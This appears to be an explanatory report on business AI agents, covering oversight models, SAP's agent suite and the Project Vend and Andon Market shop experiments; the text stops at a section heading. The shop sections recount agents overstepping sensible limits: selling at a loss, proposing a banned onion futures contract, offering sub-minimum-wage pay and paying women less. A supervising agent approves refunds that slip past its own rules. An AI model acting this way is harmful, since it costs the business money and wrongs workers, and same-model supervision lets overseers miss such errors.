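# AI agents that act across a company's systems, and how executives should set accountability and oversight

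## What it means for an AI agent to act across a company's systems

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that can use software tools, as well as produce text, to pursue a goal over many steps. Companies have begun to connect agents to the software that runs their purchasing, finance, stock, staffing and IT, and vendors such as the German business-software company SAP now sell agents for this work. A connected agent can detect a problem in one program and make changes in several others before any manager has looked at it. Companies could once assume that a person was responsible for each order, price and payment and could explain it. Executives who use agents have to decide who authorises the agents' actions, who monitors them, who can stop them and who is accountable for them, given that people will review only a small share of those actions.

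### Chatbots, fixed rules and agents

The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition, but *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 paper by the law and AI policy scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, offers a useful one. It describes systems that "independently take actions to pursue complex goals" with only limited human oversight, and contrasts them with AI that returns a single output to each human request.

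A chatbot is an older kind of AI tool. When a manager asks it about a late shipment, it gives advice, and the manager must then open the purchasing software and place an order. The chatbot doesn't change the company's records; a person has to do that.

Companies also automated work long before language models existed. A reorder rule might order 3,000 more units from the usual supplier whenever stock of an item falls below 1,000. An auditor can read that rule and predict what the software will do in every case. An agent instead receives a goal, such as keeping the shops stocked at a reasonable cost, and the model works out the steps each time, so it may take different steps on two days with similar facts. A manager can therefore predict much less from an agent's instructions than from a reorder rule. The company has to rely more on limiting what the agent can reach and on examining what it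 did.

### How the work gets done

An agent works in a cycle. Software around the model first fetches data from several of the company's programs and passes it to the model as text. The agent compares the data with what the company expected and may find, for example, that a delivery has been delayed until after stock runs out. The model then writes a plan, which the agent either recommends to a person or carries out, depending on its permissions. Finally, the agent reads the same systems again to check, for example, that the order exists and the new price shows on the website. If something failed, it plans again. This check covers only the agent's goal, so an agent told to keep heaters in stock will close the task once it finds them in stock, without checking the effect on the company's cash.

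Throughout the cycle, the model only writes text. To place an order, it writes a short structured request that names a tool, a supplier and a quantity. Ordinary software reads the request, checks whether the agent is allowed to make it, and passes it on. The answer comes back to the model as more text. The software's check is the natural place for controls, because a spending limit set there applies no matter what the model writes, as long as the agent has no other route to the same system.

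An agent reads from and writes to other programs through interfaces called connectors. Anthropic, an AI developer, introduced a common standard for them, the Model Context Protocol, in late 2024. The most important connectors lead to systems of record, the software that holds a company's authoritative data, such as its ledger and its stock, customer and staff records. An agent's wrong entry in one of these systems can spread further than a chatbot's wrong answer, because other departments and agents will treat the entry as fact and act on it.

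Large tasks often involve several agents. An orchestrator, which is a program or another agent, divides the task among them and combines their work. For example, one agent might forecast stock, another handle suppliers, and a third set prices. Each should have its own agent identity, a separate login, so that the company can set its permissions and trace its actions. If an agent uses a buyer's login to place an order, the records will show that the buyer placed it.

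Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that reorders goods needs permission to create orders with approved suppliers, but not to add suppliers or change their bank account details. The audit trail records what each agent did, on whose authority and using what information. That information is the easiest part to leave out and the hardest to reconstruct. A log may show an order for 4,000 heaters, but without the delivery forecast the agent read, nobody can tell later whether the order was sensible.

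### A late shipment

This example and its numbers are invented. A chain of shops sells an electric heater for $80. It sells 150 a day and has 2,400 in stock. Its usual supplier has 6,000 more, at $38 each, on a ship due in ten days. In twelve days, a promotion will cut the price by a fifth, and the chain expects sales to rise to 400 a day.

One night the carrier's tracking feed changes the arrival estimate from ten days to thirty-one. The agent reads that feed along with the stock system, the sales records, the supplier contracts and the promotion calendar. It calculates that the shelves will be empty by the second day of the promotion and stay empty for more than two weeks. Within a few minutes it orders 4,000 heaters from a second supplier, which charges $45 and can deliver in fourteen days. It raises the price to $86 to slow sales and recover most of the extra cost, and it moves the promotion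 back four weeks.

| Action | System the agent changes | Limit on the agent | Who would once have signed | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 4,000 heaters for $180,000 | Purchasing, and through it the ledger | $200,000 an order, approved suppliers only | Buyer and finance controller | Nothing for 24 hours, then a fee of $45,000 |
| Raise the price from $80 to $86 | Price list for shops and website | 10% up or down | Product manager | A few minutes' work, though lost sales stay lost |
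| Postpone the promotion by four weeks | Promotion calendar | 30 days | Marketing director | Nothing until the adverts go to print in three days |

Every action falls within its limit, and the plan keeps the shops from running out of heaters. But the chain has now committed $408,000 to heaters in a month for which it had budgeted $228,000. It will start the winter season with higher prices and no promotion, while its competitors advertise. It has also brought in a second supplier, when its usual supplier may have set its prices on the assumption that it was the only one. Together, these actions amount to a decision to give up market share to protect margin and supply. One chief executive might well have chosen that, while another might have accepted two weeks of empty shelves to keep a reputation for low prices. Nobody at this company made the choice, because nobody saw the three actions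 as one plan.

Under the old arrangement, four people would have had to sign, and at least one of them would probably have called another. The delay was annoying, but it was also an unplanned control. Least privilege does not replace it, because permissions apply to one system at a time and the problem here is the combined effect of actions across systems. A company could limit that combined effect too, for instance by sending a named executive any plan that touches more than two systems or commits more than $100,000 in response to a single event. No existing department is responsible for such a limit, so the company would have to assign it to someone.

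### Three forms of human review

People can review an agent's work before, while or after it acts. In the first approach, often called human in the loop, the agent prepares an action, such as an order, and waits for a person to approve it. In the second, called human on the loop, the agent acts without asking while a person watches and can stop it. In the third, people check the full record of what the agent did, or a sample of it, afterward.

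Which form of oversight works depends on whether the company can reverse the action, how large it is and how fast the agent acts. Approval suits the $180,000 order because it is large, becomes expensive to undo after a day, and can wait an hour for the buyer without loss. If the agent makes 3,000 price changes a night across the whole range, approving them at three minutes each would take 150 hours, and few people would keep reading closely through that many. A fixed cap on each change, with a person checking a sample every morning, would work better because most pricing mistakes are small and can be corrected by lunchtime.

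A reversible action can usually be undone only until a deadline, so review after the fact must happen before then to change the outcome. A reviewer who reads the agent's record every evening can still cancel the heater order for free, but one who reads it only on Fridays may not learn of the order until the company owes a $45,000 fee.

Supervision with power to stop can prevent less harm than its name implies. The supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it and reach the control. If that takes ten minutes, whatever the agent does in that time goes through. Stopping the agent also does not recall an order that the supplier has already accepted. IBM (2026), which sells AI software and consulting, provides some evidence on timing from a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives between January and April. Their organisations had an average of 54 agent incidents in the previous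 year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. Respondents rated 17% of the incidents as severe, or about nine a year for the average organisation, with more than four hours needed to contain them. A third of the severe incidents caused cascading failures in other systems.

Most agents in use in 2025 worked slowly enough, and in short enough stretches, for people to keep approving their work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and that 66% could acceptably take minutes or longer to respond. Tasks that allow this much time can often wait a little longer for a manager's approval. However, the researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks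 and events, and the fieldwork ended in November 2025. Models have since become able to work alone for far longer, so the ten-step figure reflects how cautious builders were then and is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### Oversight, accountability and liability

Oversight is the authority and practical ability to understand, correct or stop an agent. Accountability is the duty of a named person or body to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. Legal liability is a court-enforceable duty to pay compensation or a penalty. Statutes and contracts determine who bears it, regardless of the company's organisation chart. In the heater case, the head of purchasing would answer to the board for the $180,000, but perhaps only an engineer in IT could switch the agent off. The second supplier would send its invoice to the company.

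In IBM's survey of technology executives, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. This accountability without oversight is unfair to them and of little use to the company, because a person who cannot stop an agent cannot prevent the outcome they will have to answer for.

A board can also be formally responsible for AI risk while no one is clearly responsible for a particular action by an agent, such as the heater order. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026) reports a Censuswide survey of more than 3,200 senior executives in eight countries in Europe and the Middle East. Of these, 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, but they disagreed about who was responsible when an agent caused a bad outcome. The most common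 answer, the chief information or technology officer, drew 17%. Eight in ten also reported that an AI incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% cited a change in AI policy as a result.

The same executives also disagreed about liability. A fifth thought the company using the system and its vendor should share it in proportion, 14% would put it on the vendor, and 19% wanted a regulatory framework that does not yet adequately exist. These are opinions about what the law should be, and a company that treats them as current law may misjudge its liability. Liability is hard to assign partly because of what Gardhouse and colleagues discuss as the problem of many hands. One firm trains the model, another may build the agent on top of it, and a third, the deployer, uses it. Each holds only some of the information needed to explain a failure, and the researchers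 argue that requiring providers to disclose what they know does not adequately solve this problem.

### How many companies use agents, and how many are ready

Estimates of how many companies use AI agents range from a small minority to nearly all, partly because definitions differ. The highest comes from a survey of 1,879 IT leaders commissioned by OutSystems, which sells software for building applications and agents. According to Frontier Enterprise's *Enterprises mainstream agentic AI, but concerned about sprawl*, 96% of their organisations used agents "in some capacity". *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, by Sinequa, a vendor of search and AI software, is based on responses from 740 senior executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. Of these, 51% said they had agents in live use, but only 24% had deployed anything that met Sinequa's stricter test for a true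 agent.

McKinsey, a consulting firm that advises companies on adopting AI, asked whether organisations were scaling agents, which requires more than using them. Its August report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion were doing so, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IBM's *Chief AI Officers See Where AI Creates Value* (2026), a survey of 1,667 executives in charge of AI conducted with the research firm Oxford Economics, includes the question closest to the heater case. In that survey, 48% said that agents start and carry out actions across workflows. The share among companies at large is probably lower, because these executives' job is to spread AI through their companies.

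Public bodies publish more conservative estimates, though most cover AI of every kind. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared American surveys from late 2025 and found adoption estimates of 18% in one that counted each firm equally and 78% in another that weighted firms by employment. Weighting by employment gives more influence to large firms, which adopt AI soonest. Surveys of large-company executives come out high for the same reason. A Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission found that 42% of small and mid-sized EU firms used AI or software that helps to manage staff, but only 2% fully automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

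Interviews also show less autonomy than the vendors' surveys do. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports on interviews with 12 companies about agents in software work and grades their practice from 0 to 5. In production, seven companies had reached level 1, where AI assists with code, four had reached level 2, where agents handle bounded tasks such as code review, and one had reached level 3. The sample is small, but software is among the fields where businesses use agents most.

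The figure on agent governance that executives see most often comes from a Deloitte report of January 2026. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, and 21% said their organisation had a mature model for governing agents. According to Deloitte, the others lacked safeguards such as clear boundaries between decisions an agent may take alone and those that need approval, real-time monitoring, and audit trails that record the whole chain of actions. Yet 74% of respondents expected to be using agents at least moderately by 2027. Deloitte sells AI consulting, so it has a commercial interest in finding such a gap. The figure also rests on self-assessment, but the respondents all work on their companies' AI programmes and have some interest in denying a gap. About four-fifths still did not claim maturity, which makes the result hard to dismiss as self-flattery.

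Later surveys asked different questions and found somewhat better results. In IBM's survey of Europe and the Middle East, 35% of executives had agents in production and 37% said their governance could scale with them. Among the AI chiefs IBM surveyed, 73% had defined where human oversight was non-negotiable, but only 61% said the right to make decisions about AI was clearly defined and consistently applied. This suggests that some companies require a person to review certain actions but have not clearly assigned who does it.

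Among the AI chiefs who reported the strongest business results, 96% said that AI outputs could trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of the rest. This group was also nearly four times as likely to say that they could quickly pause or redirect those systems without disrupting operations. Being able to intervene quickly may let a company give its agents more autonomy, or well-run companies may be better at both. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

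## SAP's Autonomous Enterprise: agents in finance, purchasing and supply chain software

Many large companies use SAP's software to keep their accounts and track orders, stock and staff. In May 2026 SAP announced Autonomous Enterprise, a family of AI agents that work inside that software, and in October it began releasing them to customers generally. Its main promise to executives is control. An AI model may choose what to do, but each change it makes goes through the same fixed procedures as an employee's would. This protects against one kind of error, though SAP's executives sometimes speak as if it protected against every kind.

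### Joule, its agents and the gateway

Employees use the product through Joule Work, a workspace where they type or speak a request instead of opening several applications. Joule, SAP's AI assistant, passes the request to a more specialised assistant, such as one for closing the books. That assistant, an orchestrator, divides the work among agents with narrower tasks. In May, SAP (2026) said that more than 50 assistants would direct over 200 agents in finance, procurement, supply chain, staffing and customer service. In early October, SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, spoke of more than 20 assistants, according to *SAP Showcases the Autonomous Enterprise in Action* (Taylor, 2026). Three weeks later, *SAP TechEd in 2026* (MacDonald, 2026) reported 40 assistants and 300 agents, a total that included work by SAP's partners.

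An agent locates information using SAP's knowledge graph, a map of how business records, processes and interfaces relate to one another. An agent that needs a supplier's payment terms can look up where the company's software stores them and which interface can read them. Klein said the graph covers more than 7 million data fields and that this is why "Joule doesn't guess". The graph should reduce guessing about where information is, but it can't show whether the information is up to date or what the agent should conclude from it.

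SAP has also built controlled ways for other companies' agents to use its software. Ted Way, an SAP product chief, told Dotson (2026), in *SAP advances its autonomous enterprise push with smarter, governed Joule agents*, that "open protocols need governed doors." An outside agent can hand a task to a Joule agent through the Agent2Agent standard. It can also use selected SAP functions as tools through a separate gateway for the Model Context Protocol. *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026), from the SAP customer group ASUG, explains that each agent receives its own limited credentials at this gateway, so a company can see which agent made which call. About 20 customers had tried the gateway in a trial version by early July.

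### From a request to an entry in the ledger

The company and figures in this example are invented, but the stages follow SAP's descriptions and the way accounting software normally works. On 1 December, a manufacturer's financial controller asks Joule to record November freight costs that have not yet been invoiced. This entry is called an accrual, in which the company records an estimated cost in the month it used the service and corrects the estimate when the invoice arrives.

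Joule passes the request to the assistant for closing the books. According to SAP, assistants have information about the employee's role and the process, and they coordinate teams of agents. One agent finds the carrier's deliveries for November and counts 200 shipments. Another finds the contract, which sets an average price of $300 a shipment. The assistant uses these figures to propose an entry of $60,000, which adds that amount to both the month's freight costs and what the company owes.

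A model has made the choices so far, but the proposal now enters a fixed workflow. The accounting software checks that the two sides of the entry are equal, that both accounts exist, that November is still open for entries and that the agent has permission to use those accounts. It then compares the amount with the company's $100,000 approval limit for accruals. Since $60,000 is below the limit, the software posts the entry to the ledger without human approval. It assigns a document number and records the time and the login. An accountant can later reverse the entry with a second one but cannot erase it.

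### What fixed workflows catch and what they let through

Klein bases his argument for this design on a weakness of language models, which "are probabilistic and only give you the most likely answer," as he told customers in October. A fixed workflow gives the same result every time it receives the same input. SAP's agents work inside such workflows, so, as Taylor reported the argument, they draw on the application's own records, follow its rules and leave the same kind of audit trail.

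This prevents many invalid transactions. An agent that tries to post an entry that doesn't balance, or to pay a supplier who isn't in the system, gets an error message. For sensitive procedures, SAP also lets an agent start a workflow in n8n, an automation tool that follows exact rules from start to finish. Way's example was a job that needs "these five steps in this order exactly like this every single time". The agent can help decide when to run the workflow, but it cannot skip a step.

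But suppose the carrier added a fuel surcharge in October that raised the average price to $475 a shipment. It announced the surcharge in an email to the logistics department, and the contract in the system still shows $300. The accrual should have been $95,000. The agent's entry passed every check because it balanced, used the right accounts and fell within the agent's limit. As a result, November's profit is $35,000 too high. The company will correct the figure when the invoice arrives, but managers may already have made decisions based on November's results.

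Fixed workflows therefore don't prevent a valid transaction that is a bad decision. They test actions against rules written in advance, and nobody had written a rule about surcharges. The order, the price rise and the postponed promotion in the heater example would pass for the same reason. A rule that compared each accrual with the carrier's latest invoice would have caught the surcharge mistake, and companies should write more such checks before they let agents post entries unreviewed. But companies write most of their rules after a mistake shows they are needed.

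SAP could fairly reply that accountants also use outdated prices, and that the same workflow lets their mistakes through too. But an agent can spread the error further, because it can apply the same faulty method to forty subsidiaries in one night. An accountant makes the mistake only for the few carriers she handles, and a colleague may tell her about the surcharge.

The audit trail also has to record more for an agent than for an employee. An auditor can ask an accountant why she entered $60,000, but if an agent made the entry, the log has to show the $300 contract price behind it. SAP says that companies' ability "to audit decision-making" must carry over to AI. Before letting an agent post without review, a customer should check a few entries to confirm that the log contains the information behind them.

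Manoj Swaminathan, the product chief for SAP's agent suite, claimed more than the design supports. He told developers in October that for this kind of work, "You need the right answer, every single time," and pointed out that every agent complies with ISO and SOC standards. Those standards cover how an organisation manages its AI and how a service provider controls its systems, not how often an agent is right. His claim suits tasks whose answer is already in the data, such as matching a payment to an invoice. It doesn't suit estimating an unbilled cost or choosing a supplier, because nobody can look up the right answer at the time.

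In one of SAP's own demonstrations, at a user-group webinar in June, an agent reviewed a purchase order and flagged that the supplier was inactive, ASUG reported. This was an easy case, because a field in the supplier's record normally holds that fact and an ordinary rule could check it. A test with an active supplier that charged too much would have revealed more.

### Autonomy set for each process

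SAP lets customers decide how much an agent may do alone in each process. Klein advised keeping human approval where the risk is high and allowing more automation for routine work. Swaminathan told Dotson (2026), in *SAP expands Joule into an agentic work layer*, that companies should be able to observe agents and audit their activity before delegating a process to them.

This is sensible, and better than one setting for the whole company. A manufacturer could let an agent match payments to invoices and review a sample later, while a person approved every new supplier. The weakness is that one process often relies on a check in another. In October, SAP announced SAP Pay, a service that can pay a supplier automatically once the company has approved the invoice. If a person approves every invoice, a person has in effect approved every payment. If the accounts department later lets an agent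 approve invoices below $10,000, no person checks those payments either, even though the payment setting hasn't changed. Whoever changes a setting should first check how it affects every later step, through to payment.

Agents can also weaken the old rule that different people must order goods, approve the invoice and pay it. The rule makes fraud harder because one person usually can't cheat alone. A company could appear to follow it by giving these jobs to three agents with separate logins. But if all three run on the same model and read the same forged invoice, they may all accept it. At least one of the three steps should stay with a person, or with a fixed check that does not depend on the model's reading of the document.

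Settings for each process also don't address combined effects like those in the heater example, where purchasing, pricing and marketing each had a reasonable limit. Some of SAP's planned agents might help. Constellation Research's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) describes planning agents that detect a change, simulate several scenarios and model the effect on the company's performance measures before they recommend actions or update plans. Such agents could show an executive the combined cost of the order, the price rise and the delay.

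### What customers run and what they are still trying

In *SAP Puts the Autonomous Enterprise to Work*, SAP (2026) presented four customers as proof that the product was "already driving measurable value". The customers' own statements were more modest. The table combines them with statements from other customers SAP named in May and late October.

| Organisation | What the AI does | Stage the organisation or SAP described |
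|---|---|---|
| SAP | Helps staff find data and complete tasks | Live for 110,000 employees |
| LC Waikiki, a fashion retailer | Answers questions about purchase orders and links to the transaction | In use |
| PwC | Points out possible billing errors | Assistant developed with SAP, with more joint work planned |
| Nestlé | Ranks unpaid customer bills and recommends a next step | Something the software "can" do |
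| Novartis | Analyses suppliers' bids and supports negotiation | Pilot, recently launched |
| Bosch Digital | Joule Work and the first assistants and agents | Testing, with daily use as the next step |
| Morgan Foods | Will connect demand, stock and supplier data | Preparing its systems |

None of these customers described an agent that places an order or posts an entry on its own. Their agents mostly answer questions, rank work or recommend a step, and an employee then acts. SAP says its own staff use Joule for hundreds of thousands of tasks a day, but it doesn't say how many of those are questions and how many change records. The public evidence from customers therefore barely tests the design claim, which is about what happens when agents make changes.

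SAP's performance figures have a similar gap, because its announcements don't include how often an agent's own entries are wrong. An executive would need to know that before deciding whether to remove an approval step. The company reports productivity gains of 20% in its own finance, staffing and procurement departments. For customers, it says that one assistant can cut the time needed to close the books by up to 68% and another can lower the total cost of ownership by 15%. It also says early users of a trade assistant spent up to 50% less effort on classifying goods. At LC Waikiki, a question that used to take up to ten minutes now takes about three seconds. These figures come from SAP, several are best cases, and almost all measure speed or cost. The retailer's 50% reduction in manual errors is the closest to a measure of quality, but it covers mistakes made by people.

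SAP also says its tools cut the time to build an agent from 13 hours to two and a half in internal tests. Bühlmann (2026) noted in *KI-Agenten müssen ihren Nutzen noch beweisen* ("AI agents have yet to prove their worth") that no independent figures yet exist for complex customer environments.

SAP's technology chief, Philipp Herzig, said in late October that the whole platform was generally available, according to Tredger's *SAP beefs up Business AI Platform and Joule* (2026). SAP's Japanese subsidiary began offering standard agents on 1 December, according to クラウド Watch's *SAPジャパン、自律型エンタープライズ向けAI基盤を強化* (2026). This is progress since May, when the research firm Forrester found that most of the 224 agents and 51 assistants SAP had announced were in a mixture of released, early-adopter and preview versions. Netzwoche's *SAP proklamiert das autonome Unternehmen, SAP-User würdigen Wahlfreiheit*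 (2026), a Swiss trade report, noted that most of what SAP presented in early October was not new.

Customers in the German-speaking countries, SAP's home market, were unimpressed for more practical reasons. As SAP was presenting in Las Vegas, Jens Hungershausen, chairman of the user group DSAG, said that the technology exists but that a gap remains between SAP's vision, the products available and the benefit to customers, according to Inside IT's *DSAG fordert Roadmaps statt KI-Visionen* (2026). In a DSAG survey last spring, 54% of companies still relied on SAP's older generation of business software. SAP offers these companies only selected AI functions, and only if they commit to moving most of their systems to its cloud. Hungershausen also said that most member companies currently use AI from other vendors. Those companies urgently need to know what an outside agent may do in SAP's software.

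### When another company supplies the agents

SAP tightened its rules in spring 2026 to restrict outside agents that call its interfaces to plan, select or carry out actions, unless they use a route that SAP endorses. SAP explained that agents with little information about a system tend to work by trial and error, and that they make so many calls that it had to slow down some customers' traffic to protect others.

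Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) argued that SAP's motive was largely commercial. SAP would decide how rivals' agents reached customers' data and would meter the traffic, but it had not disclosed its prices for 2027. DSAG made a similar complaint in E3 Magazine, asking SAP to spell out its promised fair-use model. SAP's position had softened by July, when ASUG reported that customers could use other companies' gateways at their own risk and that the policy prohibited only one interface outright, an internal one that some companies had been using to extract large amounts of data.

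An agent that checks its work has to read the same systems again, and so does a separate program that monitors the agent. If SAP charges for each of those reads, customers will have a reason to check less. A company negotiating a contract for 2027 could ask SAP to waive or cap charges for monitoring traffic.

In SAP's preferred route, an outside agent must send its request to a Joule agent, whereas Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, lets an outside agent start a fixed action directly, such as creating a record or running a report (Techzine, 2026). This weakens the safety case for sending everything through Joule, because fixed workflows can constrain an outside agent without a second AI model. A second model may help, since SAP's agents have more information about SAP's processes. But it may also misinterpret the first agent's request, and an investigator would then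 have to reconstruct the choices of two models.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with Frontier, a platform announced in February 2026 that works across software from many vendors. It connects agents to a company's data warehouses, customer records, support tickets and internal applications. Frontier can manage agents from OpenAI, the customer or other suppliers, and it gives each agent its own identity and permissions. OpenAI first opened the platform to a limited group of customers and said wider release would follow within months. Early adopters included HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber. Later in February, OpenAI enlisted Accenture, Boston Consulting Group, Capgemini and McKinsey to help companies use Frontier.

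The attraction of such a layer is that it works across many systems. In the heater example, a program that handled the order, the price change and the promotion together could add up their effects and hold the plan for an executive to review. SAP's software could do this only if all three actions passed through it. But OpenAI does not own the ledger, the price list or the promotion calendar, so each control depends on two companies' products working together.

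A company might set permissions in Frontier that limit a purchasing agent to $50,000 an order. If the agent reaches SAP's software through a shared login that can place orders of any size, only Frontier enforces the limit, and SAP's log shows the same login for every agent. If the agent has its own credentials in both systems, the stricter limit applies and both logs identify the agent. The audit trail is also split between the systems, because Frontier can record what the agent read and planned, while SAP's software records the order. An investigator needs both records and a common reference number to connect them.

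Stopping the agent is harder still. Switching it off in Frontier prevents new requests, but orders already in SAP's workflow continue. Blocking its credentials in SAP's software protects the ledger, but the agent may keep changing prices elsewhere. SAP can also unintentionally leave a task half finished by slowing traffic or withdrawing an interface. In the heater case, that could mean a higher price and a postponed promotion but no extra heaters.

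SAP addresses this division with its AI Agent Hub, a central register of a company's agents, including those from other vendors. Microsoft introduced a similar product, Agent 365, in May. A register is useful because a company cannot supervise agents it doesn't know it has, but listing agents does not necessarily give the company power over them. Forrester's *SAP Sapphire 2026* (2026) accepted that SAP could discover and list outside agents but considered it unproven that the hub could enforce rules on them as it does on SAP's own.

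SAP leaves customers to check whether other vendors' products comply with its policy. Only the customer has contracts with both SAP and the other vendor, so it will also have to test their products together. Before going live, it could have an agent start an order that touches several systems, stop the agent halfway and see which changes remain in each system.

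## Businesses run by AI: Project Vend, Andon Market and MMM-Bench

SAP's named customers mostly use agents that recommend a step for an employee to take. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI systems, has gone further by letting its agents choose stock, set prices, bargain with customers and hire staff. People reviewed few of those decisions beforehand. The businesses are tiny and some are partly stunts, but they are probably the closest public equivalent to a company that lets agents decide. They often went wrong in ways that spending limits and approval steps would not have caught.

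### The office shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed it. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions to "generate profits" and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and, without Claudius knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

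The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that when one customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes, which were popular in the office, without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss. Customers talked it into many discount codes. When an employee pointed out that a 25% employee discount made little sense because nearly every customer was an employee, Claudius agreed and announced the end of the codes, but was offering them again within days. For reasons Anthropic never established, it also began to write as if it were a person overnight on 31 March, and the next morning it promised to wear a blue blazer while delivering orders.

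Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase later that year, which used newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5) and better tools. Claudius now had customer records, a browser for comparing suppliers and a way to collect payment before ordering. Its stock system always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic withheld any way to pay suppliers, so Claudius had to ask a person before every purchase. People also still delivered the goods and stocked the shelves.

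Anthropic added a second machine in San Francisco and, because staff elsewhere felt left out, branches in New York and London. The business improved, and weeks with a loss became rare. Claudius was only partly responsible for the improvement, because Anthropic's staff had spent months trying to trick it into bad deals and many had grown bored of asking for discounts.

### A chief executive with the same weaknesses

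Because Claudius gave too much away, the experimenters added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a shared channel. In one message, Cash required its approval for every financial decision and banned any price with a margin below 50%.

Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A board that saw only the first two figures would have thought the problem solved. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. A 20% discount on a $50 item costs the shop $10, whereas a full refund costs it $50, and a refund approved by Cash broke neither of Cash's rules. Anthropic thought the shop may have started to make money despite having Cash as its chief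 executive.

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius shared many blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. It suspects that training the model to be helpful made both agents behave like a friend who wants to be nice. Cash had a sterner job description, but a job description changes a model's behavior much less than training does. Cash also received these requests from Claudius, so it probably read each customer's story in the words of an agent already inclined to agree.

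A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose an AI shopkeeper handles 1,000 requests and is about to grant 100 that it should refuse. Two supervising agents review all 1,000 requests, and each is 90% accurate, so each makes 100 errors. The first supervisor's errors are spread evenly, so it lets through 10 of the 100 bad requests. The second makes 80 of its errors on the bad requests, so it lets through 80. A company that tests a supervising agent on its own will not see this difference. It has to test the supervisor on the cases that the supervised agent gets wrong.

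Project Vend doesn't prove that the shared model caused the trouble. Anthropic changed models, tools and instructions over the same months, and it did not report a comparison with a supervisor from another developer. Such a supervisor might have been firmer, but it might also have made the same mistakes, because developers train their models in similar ways. Agents in a team may also check poorly because they leave problems for one another to fix.

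Letting two similar agents talk without a person present caused another problem. Cash and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until firmer instructions eventually stopped this. A third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other branded goods, was more successful than Cash, and Anthropic credits the clear division of work. That agent had its own tools and job, and didn't have to judge Claudius.

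### Why a checklist did more

One of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before responding to a customer's request for it. Anthropic remarked that it had rediscovered the value of bureaucracy. Claudius began quoting higher prices and longer waits, both of which were more realistic.

The checklist worked better than Cash, the chief executive, because it brought in new information. Cash gave a second opinion on facts Claudius already had, while the checklist had Claudius look up facts it lacked, such as the cost of a tungsten cube. An agent with that figure needs much less firmness to refuse an offer below cost. A checklist is also inexpensive. Before adding a supervising agent, a company should find out what the original agent failed to look up.

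A procedure written into an agent's instructions is still weaker than the fixed workflows in SAP's software, because the agent can skip it. It also covers only the situations that the people who wrote it thought of. For example, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price agreed now. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the agreed price and the market price. If onions cost $0.80 a pound in January, the shop would owe the customer $60. Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

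The human check on purchases might not have stopped this contract, because the shop would have agreed to it months before any payment was due. In another case, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by offering an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. That offer involved no purchase to approve either. An employee caught each mistake by reading the conversation. Companies tend to require approval when money is paid out, but an agent that can write to outsiders can make promises long before then, so the approval rule should cover contracts and job offers as well as payments.

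### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and put an agent called Luna in charge. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that the company signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the shop's name, look, stock, prices and opening hours. It also commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It follows events through security cameras, email and a phone line.

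People remained available to help with problems. In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Andon Market's agent, Luna, says it makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and consults a human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure of the strategy. Its examples from one week included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, art sold on commission and a change to a worker's schedule. This arrangement depends on the agent recognising that it needs help, so it won't raise a problem it has lost track of.

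The early purchases were uneven. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) gives the main example in its headline. SFist, a local news site, reported in a headline that month that Luna paid female employees less. Unequal pay is hard to catch by approving one job offer at a time, because each wage may look reasonable until someone compares it with the others. The same difficulty arose with orders and prices in the heater example.

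By August, the shop had made sales but no profit, according to Stan. A photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, from December, shows $26,247.21 on the shop's tablet. The figure has no label, so it could be remaining cash, total sales or something else. If it is cash, Luna has used up almost three-quarters of its starting money in eight months, which would be a poor result even for a new shop.

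### The worker who was late

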